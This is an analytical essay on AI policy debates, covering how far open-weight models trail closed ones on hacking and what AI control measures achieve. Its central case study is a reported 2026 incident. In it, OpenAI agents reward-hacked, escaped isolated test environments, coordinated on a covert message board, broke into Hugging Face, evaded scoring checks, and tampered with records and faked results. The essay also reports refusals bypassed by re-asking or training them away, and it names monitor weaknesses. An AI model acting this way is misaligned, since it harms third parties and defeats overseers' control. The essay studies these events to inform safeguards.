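The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the normal-technology essay is among the best writing on AI, and agrees that its account of jobs fits the evidence so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) also considers the possibility that the essay is wrong, and that AI systems will begin to build better AI systems whose abilities advance faster than the economy, the law and government. He contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

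According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, Thompson argues that AI's dangers are unusual because AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. If so, past technologies would be a poor guide. Thompson writes that he can understand treating AI as an abnormal technology that requires "extraordinary regulations", under which governments would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal, which implies support for such rules, though he does not specify them.

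Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it responds to predicted instead of demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring companies to get a licence before releasing any powerful model would meet the first two criteria, but not the third if a legislature passed the requirement after a proper debate. They do not object to every intervention that meets some of these criteria, and they accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

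They fear that milder rules would become stricter over time. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable closed models, and finally, perhaps, the publication of research. Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these controls, and encryption later made online banking possible.

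The example is a good warning about governments that overestimate a danger. It also shows that a government can lift a mistaken restriction, although the restriction harmed the people it held back in the meantime. A mistaken release of a model's weights, however, is permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw it altogether. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of these for the copies that others hold, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

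The release of GLM-5.3 shows how little time a developer may leave itself to find problems. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic later weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers just asked again a few times.

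The best argument for restriction may be that attackers can adopt new abilities faster than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can use a new ability without going through the slow process of adoption that organisations do. That slowness reassures them about jobs, but it also means that a hospital will be as slow to adopt new defences as it is to adopt everything else. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, can reply that his company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But Hugging Face is full of AI engineers, so its experience is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

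*AI is not normal technology*, an essay opposing Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, since AI would only have to make them easier to produce and would not need to act on its own. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because it would be too dangerous for a country facing something so abnormal to slow down its defences. The two sides therefore disagree much less about whether to build resilience than about whether it is enough.

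### How long restriction lasts

The evidence suggests that restrictions on the best closed models currently delay the spread of their abilities by only months. A ten-year delay would justify a great deal of effort. Researchers estimate the current delay by testing an open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed about as well.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | How far open models trail |
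|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task a model can complete | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | General index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives both Epoch estimates, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the Lyptus estimate. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model that trails the best closed model by the same 5.7 months could therefore complete tasks about half as long.

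AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On tasks that both could solve reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

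The agreement between these estimates is a little misleading. Epoch AI equates the average gap in general ability with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise. The range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model in the spring, included GPT-5.5's estimated score. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because open models run through outside hosting companies may perform worse than they can.

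Results for particular models differ even more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, fell far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Yet in Anthropic's tests on the same set of flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so on this one measure the ability stayed out of public hands for about four months.

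### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor see the short delay as a reason to build resilience quickly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and reads a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

The figures do support planning for dangerous hacking abilities to spread within a year. They cannot show that a few months are worthless, because that depends on how long defenders need. If a defence takes D months to put in place and the ability stays restricted for L months, attackers can use the ability against undefended targets for

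exposure = D − L

months, or not at all if L is longer than D. The preparation times below are invented, and the sums assume that defenders start work on the day the closed model appears and that attackers cannot misuse the closed model itself.

| Time needed to prepare | Exposure with no delay | With a 4-month delay | With a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a browser) | 1 month | None | None |
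| 6 months (a large company) | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 24 months (a hospital's old equipment) | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

A delay that fully protects the browser does fairly little to protect the hospital. Restriction therefore helps most where people are ready to use the time, which is a reason not to treat it as an alternative to resilience. The hospital could gain far more from halving the time it needs to prepare than from a longer restriction.

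The figures also cannot show how long a stricter policy would last, because they all come from a period when several companies chose to publish the weights of their best models. A ban on publishing weights might lengthen the delay considerably if enough countries enforced it. It might also fail because one country refused, and it would certainly have the drawbacks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Since the lag was measured under today's weak restrictions, it is poor evidence against strong ones. Their argument that strong restrictions would become steadily more intrusive has to be judged separately.

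The estimates are even less informative about biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. An open model might trail by four months in general ability but by much more or less in knowledge relevant to pathogens.

### Evidence on attack and defence

Much of the dispute depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same model, and very few of these tests measure that. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A more useful experiment would give both sides the same model, on copies of a real hospital or company network, and record how often the attackers succeed and how long the defenders take to recover. Repeating it with a stronger model would show which side gains more from the improvement.

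For software, researchers could track how many devices still lack a fix on the day someone uses that fix to build a working attack. In Epoch's test, building the attack took 12 to 48 hours. Researchers could also check whether well-tested programs are running out of flaws. If Mozilla's monthly count of flaws falls steadily while its testers keep getting better models, its prediction that defenders can win will be much more believable. If the count stays high, attackers will probably keep finding flaws too.

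Narayanan and Kapoor complain that almost nobody knows how criminals use AI, because most public records of incidents come from news stories. Reports from victims and investigators could show how often attacks depended on an open model and whether ordinary defences would have stopped them. Trusted testers could measure how many suppliers catch a prohibited DNA order, and whether people with an AI model get past more suppliers than people without one.

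## Whether safeguards around a model hold when the model is highly capable

A hospital can prepare for criminals who use AI much as it prepares for other criminals, but a developer has a harder problem if its own model starts looking for a way past the safeguards. The model is already inside the developer's systems and may be better at hacking than the people who built the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think that enough layers of ordinary protection can keep AI systems under control, but some of their critics think this will work only for a while.

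### Control without alignment

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor look for controls that lie between sealing an AI system off completely and having a person approve everything it does. Auditors can assess a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. People can monitor it in use and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. Developers can also follow the principle of least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to invent more such controls as AI spreads.

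They credit alignment with making language models less harmful, but they see a danger in giving a model the context it would need to recognise misuse. The model would have to hold a great deal of information about its users, which would conflict with the principle of least privilege and give thieves more to steal.

The main reply came in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. The group agrees that control matters while AI is close to human ability, because it gains time. In the group's own published scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group objects that ordinary computer security depends on conditions that would not hold against a hostile superintelligence. Defenders usually know which parts of their own system they can trust. A spam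 filter, for example, does not work against its owner. Most attackers will not spend a government's resources on one victim, and no hacker can permanently escape the law or rewrite it.

The AI Futures Project thinks that no set of technical barriers could replace alignment. It compares alignment to making sure that a spy agency's staff are loyal. However good its computer security is, the agency still has to worry that its own staff may be working for another country.

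The two sides start from different premises:

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| **How capable AI will become** | In many important tasks, people already perform close to the limit of what is possible | AI will improve itself until it far exceeds people, starting within 2 to 10 years of 2025 |
| **How fast powerful AI comes into use** | Slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations are cautious | At the speed of the boldest users, including the AI companies themselves |
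| **How to treat the risk of a hostile system** | As the most speculative of the risks they discuss | As uncertain, but serious enough to prepare for now |

Much of the dispute is therefore about forecasts. The AI Futures Project concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI never became very intelligent or independent. An incident with the models of 2026 can provide evidence on whether a leading developer uses the ordinary layers of protection, and whether those layers work on a model that is already a very good hacker, but it can't settle what would happen with a far stronger model. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

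### From a missing file to a break-in

The incident began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet but had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nobody had meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time and began to probe an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service, asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

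In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents taking the ExploitGym test set up a new message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep separate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

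Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that they did much of this within 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

Greenblatt (2026) recounts that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked for every task in the ExploitGym test. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of them worked on ways to get past this check, and they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

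### Cheating, persistence and ability

There is plenty of evidence here for the capability-centred account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. One agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

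The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed fairly constant during that training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of legitimate training, in which agents learn to work together through an approved tool.

The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these were probably impossible, yet the 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

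Time may explain some of this difference. An agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, while an agent with an impossible one has longer to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer. The remedy is much the same in either case. An agent should be able to report that a task is broken and stop without losing its reward. OpenAI has since expanded its training for this.

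Most of the agents that joined the attack had recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board quickly took part. A few refused, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But refusals did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of other agents carried on.

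The model's ability mattered as well as its aims, because a weaker model equally prone to cheating would have stayed stuck in its test environment, as the agent with the spreadsheet did in May.

### Connections, monitors and missed warnings

The complex-systems account starts with the service that supplied the software packages. Many test machines used it, and OpenAI had given them the same login. This connected agents that were meant to be isolated, much as a shared pool of resources connected the components in Paul and Nandy's experiment.

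Once the agents were in contact, they influenced each other's behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the code might do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Together, the agents reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. This is close to the danger that Tomašev and colleagues describe. A test of one properly isolated agent would probably have underestimated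 what the group could do, and perhaps also how readily its members would break rules.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these evaluations. Even so, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand how important it was.

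Perrow might not have called this a normal accident, because OpenAI had about six weeks to act between the late-May sighting and the start of the July attack. Still, no single team seems to have had all the relevant information, which is a common problem in complex systems.

It would be difficult to say which account better explains the incident. If the models had stopped when they met an impossible task, the shared service would probably have done no harm. If OpenAI had understood the May warning and acted on it, the same models might never have reached Hugging Face. Repairs to the service and the reporting process are quicker to make and easier to check, but better-behaved models would also help in places that nobody has thought to watch.

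### Testing the safeguards that were missing

After the incident, OpenAI tested the protections it had left off by running ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that surround its models in commercial products. With these in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold compared with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for testing research models.

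This result is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the wording "can drop" suggests that the reduction may not always be so large. The result may also come from a different model from the one that led the attack. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the main model was unavailable even to its own researchers by the time they investigated.

A 100-fold reduction may also be too little when a developer runs many agents at once. If 20,000 agents take a test and one in every 1,000 would try to break out, OpenAI could expect 20 attempts. A 100-fold reduction would lower that to 0.2, which still leaves about an 18% chance of at least one attempt (1 − e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.18), and an agent that succeeded could tell the others how. The benefit could be larger than this calculation implies, because most of the July agents joined something that others had started.

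Standing instructions protect people only if the model follows them. The 100-fold figure is therefore better evidence for alignment than for control, and it gives little reason to expect protection from the hostile system that worries the AI Futures Project.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer is closer to pure control. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a separate model examines the action and can block it or ask the user. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript it tested from the attack. Catching most of them may be enough when an attack takes many steps. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, only about 1% of attacks with five such actions would go unnoticed (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). In practice, the reviewer's misses would not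 be independent, and an agent could learn from each refusal.

### Replaying the attack

In October, OpenAI reported on a replay of the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring switched on. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders could then have intervened well before the models reached outside services.

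That belief is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline, in which agents reached the internet on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the alert came only a little more than 30 hours before the break-in began, it would have come on 9 or 10 July, early enough to protect Hugging Face but probably too late to keep every agent off the internet.

A replay is also an easier test than a live attack, because the recorded agents could not change their behaviour in response to the monitors. During its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the replay may overstate the system's performance. And replaying a known attack cannot show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on ordinary days.

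An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June but let the run continue. For the most serious alerts, the company now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change may be as important as the better monitors, since the person on call no longer has to prove that something is wrong before pausing the activity.

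OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of inference, the computing that a model uses to produce its output, and says the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. To limit the expense, OpenAI runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity all the time and uses more expensive AI reviewers only on what the detectors flag.

### The September incident

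In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Business Today reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards.

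This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to deal with an event that nobody had recorded in advance. But it is one incident, and it cannot show how many others the monitors missed.

The isolation failed again in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face and despite stricter network controls. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. This failure fits that view. It also supports layering safeguards, since a second safeguard of a different kind caught what the isolation let through.

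### What the capability threshold required

By July, OpenAI had treated its models as having High capability in cybersecurity for five months. At that level, its framework required security controls during development, but it required safeguards against misalignment only before release or large-scale internal use.

The model behind most of the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI had no plan to release it. The framework therefore called for a secure test environment, which OpenAI had tried to provide. It is less clear whether the framework also called for monitoring. That depends on whether tens of thousands of agents taking a test count as large-scale internal use, and the phrase seems to fit employees using a model at work better than an evaluation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

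The stricter rules for Critical models did not yet apply, because OpenAI first raised the possibility that a model was Critical in August, with Astra. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards in order to measure what its models could do, so a threshold that applied only after the measurement could not protect anyone during it.

OpenAI could have avoided this by assuming before each test that the model might do very well. It has since moved in that direction. In August it acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework, and it now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This safeguard still depends on how capable the model is, but no longer on whether OpenAI plans to release it.

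A better threshold would have fixed only part of the problem. Monitoring the tests would probably have exposed the message board much sooner, but no finding about a model's ability would have made the team that saw the board in May tell the people who restarted the tests in July.

### From the July agents to stronger models

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that the July attack succeeded where ordinary protections were missing or switched off, and the later tests suggest that several of those protections would have helped. The incident fits less well with their expectation that people will adopt dangerous technology cautiously, because one of the world's leading AI companies ran tens of thousands of hacking agents without using monitors it already had. The AI Futures Project had predicted that the boldest users would set the pace, which seems right in this case.

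The independent investigation can add little to the argument because its scope was narrow. It did not cover whether safeguards would have worked, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they relied on AI to read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it missed some tampering. Using the same model in the attack and the investigation clearly creates a risk of common-cause failure.

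It was also fairly easy to tell what the July agents intended. At least a fifth of those studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, although all the examples found were small. The deception was aimed at the scoring program, and the agents showed little interest in deceiving people or disguising their written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so a model that planned an escape while writing something harmless would be a much harder test for them. OpenAI has already found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when pushed to do so.

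It is uncertain how far the tampering got, even in July. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two findings may concern different records. The investigators could also see the steps agents had taken to set up the deception, and a monitor might have caught those steps.

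Stronger models may also leave less time to respond. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and then allows staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Together these steps could take an hour, which was short compared with the 30 hours available in the replay. If agents could carry out the same attack thirty times as fast, those 30 hours would shrink to one, and the alert and review could use all of it. OpenAI wants to move towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. This would remove the human delay but leave the decision to a program, and the July agents spent days looking for ways to fool a program.

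## Where the safeguards conflict and where they support each other

An automatic shutdown can stop an attack that is too fast for staff to handle, but it may also override the only people who understand what has gone wrong. Several other safeguards that make sense separately also conflict with each other.

### Central command or local judgement

Perrow found this problem in power stations and chemical plants. In *Accidents, Normal*, he argues that tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complex interactions require local decisions, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. The most dangerous systems have both features, and Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be both centralised and decentralised.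 He found that risky systems usually erred towards central control. The only solution he saw was a massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient.

OpenAI needed both kinds of authority in the summer of 2026. Only some of its staff knew about the agents' message board, but once the attack on Hugging Face began, an engineer who stopped one agent would have left hundreds of others running.

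Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations manage both. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of their work, lists giving authority to the people closest to a danger as one of the features these organisations share. The researchers often cite the aircraft carrier, which has a strict chain of command but lets even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing.

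Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one, and that the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. Carriers also have slack in peacetime, when they can delay or divert aircraft. Without that slack, sensible local decisions can add up to a disaster. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable all made decisions without knowing how those decisions affected one another.

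Even so, the sailor's one-way authority is probably the best model for AI. Anyone who sees a problem could stop an agent, but only a central team could restart it. OpenAI's new rule to pause first after a serious alert is a step in this direction.

Letting many people stop a system makes unnecessary stops more likely. If 50 people can stop it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so needlessly in a given month, there is about a 39% chance of at least one needless stop that month (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). A laboratory can accept that for a training run, but a bank whose payments stopped that often would soon lose its customers. One-way authority therefore removes most of the conflict where stopping is harmless, but much less where people depend on the system.

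The same conflict arises across a whole industry. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who can control an AI system, with governments at the top, followed by model developers, application developers, organisations that use AI, and individual users. They associate nonproliferation with control at the highest possible level and resilience with control at the lowest. Perrow's analysis suggests that neither level is always the right place for control. For example, a bank knows its own payments best, but it may not know that three other banks have stopped paying for the same reason.

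### One well-tested model or several different ones

Suppose a group of banks can pay for 30,000 tests of AI payment agents, each simulating one day's work. If one model passes them all, the banks can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1 day in 10,000 (3 ÷ 30,000), at least in conditions like those of the tests. If they divide the tests equally among three models, and each model passes its 10,000, that limit rises to about 3 days in 10,000 for each.

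The table shows how often every bank would fail on the same day in the worst case these results allow, with each of the three models serving a third of the banks.

| Arrangement | Days in 10,000 on which every bank fails |
|---|---|
| One model | 1 |
| Three models that fail independently | Almost none |
| Three models, a tenth of failures common to all three | 0.3 |
| Three models, half of failures common to all three | 1.5 |

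Using three models triples the average number of bank failures in every case, because each model is less thoroughly tested. But it makes a total failure less likely if the models share less than a third of their failures. There is evidence that language models often make the same mistakes, so this condition may not hold.

Tomašev and colleagues say that using a single model may have another advantage, because agents copied from it may be less misaligned with one another. That should make them easier to coordinate, but coordination is only useful if the agents are doing something people want. One model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, and its copies worked together effectively.

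Variety also doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its software took a signal from the unfolding legs as a sign that it had landed, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A second program, written by a different team to the same specification, would probably have made the same error. Shared maintenance can also make separate parts fail together. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seals out of each one.

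Designers can avoid some of this conflict by using one well-tested model for the main work and a different kind of check on its output, such as a fixed limit on payments. For tasks that need judgement, though, the banks still have to choose between one model and several. One model is better if they mainly want fewer failures on average, while several make more sense if a day without any payments would be much worse than three days on which a third of them stop.

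### More context or less access

Giving a monitor more information about a situation helps it judge better, but also increases what an attacker could steal by breaking into it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its scheme to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, contains an example of the benefit. The model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Someone who saw only the payment order might well have approved it.

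A monitor that could read customers' emails and phone records as well as their payments would also be very attractive to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor further object that giving AI systems more data and more authority over safety decisions can create the kind of powerful, autonomous system people feared. One of their examples is a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious.

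The best reply is to separate what the monitor can read from what it can do. The bank could let it read a great deal but give only three answers: allow a payment, hold it, or ask a person. Each answer conveys at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), so an attacker who took over the monitor and used its answers as a code could leak no more than about 200 characters of ordinary text over 1,000 decisions a day. If the monitor could send email, the attacker might leak the entire customer database in an afternoon.

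A thief could still break into the computer where the monitor keeps its data. To reduce that risk, the bank could collect emails and phone records only for suspicious payments and delete them afterwards. But then it would have to decide which payments are suspicious without that context, and the frauds that most need context to detect are the ones that look normal without it. The bank could always collect the context for large payments, which would have covered the $1.5 million transfer but not a thousand smaller ones. Good design can greatly reduce this conflict but not eliminate it.

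### Limits that slow the defender

A rate limit that gives people time to stop a runaway agent can also slow the program they use to stop it. Suppose an attacking agent takes over 10 of a company's servers a minute, and a defending agent starts work 20 minutes later. If the defender is limited to restoring 10 servers a minute, the number under the attacker's control stays at 200 until the attacker has no more servers to take over. If the limit is 50 a minute, the defender can restore them all in five minutes, even while the attack continues. The company's limits may not apply to an attacker from outside.

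The company could set different limits for different actions. A defending agent could disconnect servers and cancel passwords quickly, because people can undo those actions, but it would need permission to delete files or change code. This resembles the sailor's one-way authority and has a similar drawback. A faulty or hijacked defender could disconnect a healthy network within minutes, so it still needs its own limit, though a higher one.

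Within one organisation, this is probably the easiest of the four conflicts to design around. It becomes much harder if the attacker is an AI system that has escaped human control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, discusses a proposal for a still-hypothetical "hunter/killer" AI that would find and remove such a system. He thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which would leave people with two dangerous systems to control.

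### Using a delay to make repairs

Restricting a powerful model can give people time to prepare before attackers have something similar. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer", during which people already know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI.

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that the buffer can last long. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she expects any given level of ability to become cheaper to match. Work that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

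Toner says the buffer can be lengthened in two ways: developers can delay the general release of an ability, and researchers can forecast it earlier, for example by testing how much current models help people make biological weapons. An extra month of warning is worth as much as an extra month of delay if people use it to prepare. The preparations need not involve AI, and her examples include stocks of protective equipment and plans for recovering from a major cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on which systems developers build and how those systems spread.

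The value of a delay depends heavily on what people do with it. Suppose 10,000 systems have a serious flaw, and attackers will get a model that can exploit it in four months. If repairs halve the number of vulnerable systems every two months, the number left after four months is

10,000 × (½)^(4/2) = 2,500

or a quarter of the total. If nobody patches anything, all 10,000 are still exposed and the delay has merely postponed the attacks.

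Slow repairs are only a little better than none. If the number of vulnerable systems halves every year, 79% of them are still vulnerable after a four-month delay. Doubling the delay to eight months would reduce that to 63%, and so would doubling the speed of repairs. A government that struggles to enforce a longer restriction could therefore get the same result by helping people patch faster.

### Early access for defenders

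Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. About 50 organisations got the model first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the scheme in June to about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. OpenAI's Daybreak gives trusted users fuller access to a model that the public can already use in a restricted form.

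Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly and had reported more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose public code often depends on volunteers for repairs. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. By then, the projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code had less trouble, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a different Anthropic model that was already on sale.

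The gap had widened by the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had listed by November. The list had gained almost 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

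Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 217 flaws as fixed because of the project. The true number must be higher, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The list behind the 217 figure evidently leaves out many discoveries too, because The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of verified flaws at 129,000 or more in October. In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish unpatched flaws, but it could publish more about how many flaws its partners have fixed.

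On this evidence, early access helps most when the organisation that gets the model can also change the software and deliver the update. Otherwise, paying for more maintainers would probably do more good than extending the delay. Anthropic's partnership to help maintainers deal with bug reports is a sensible start.

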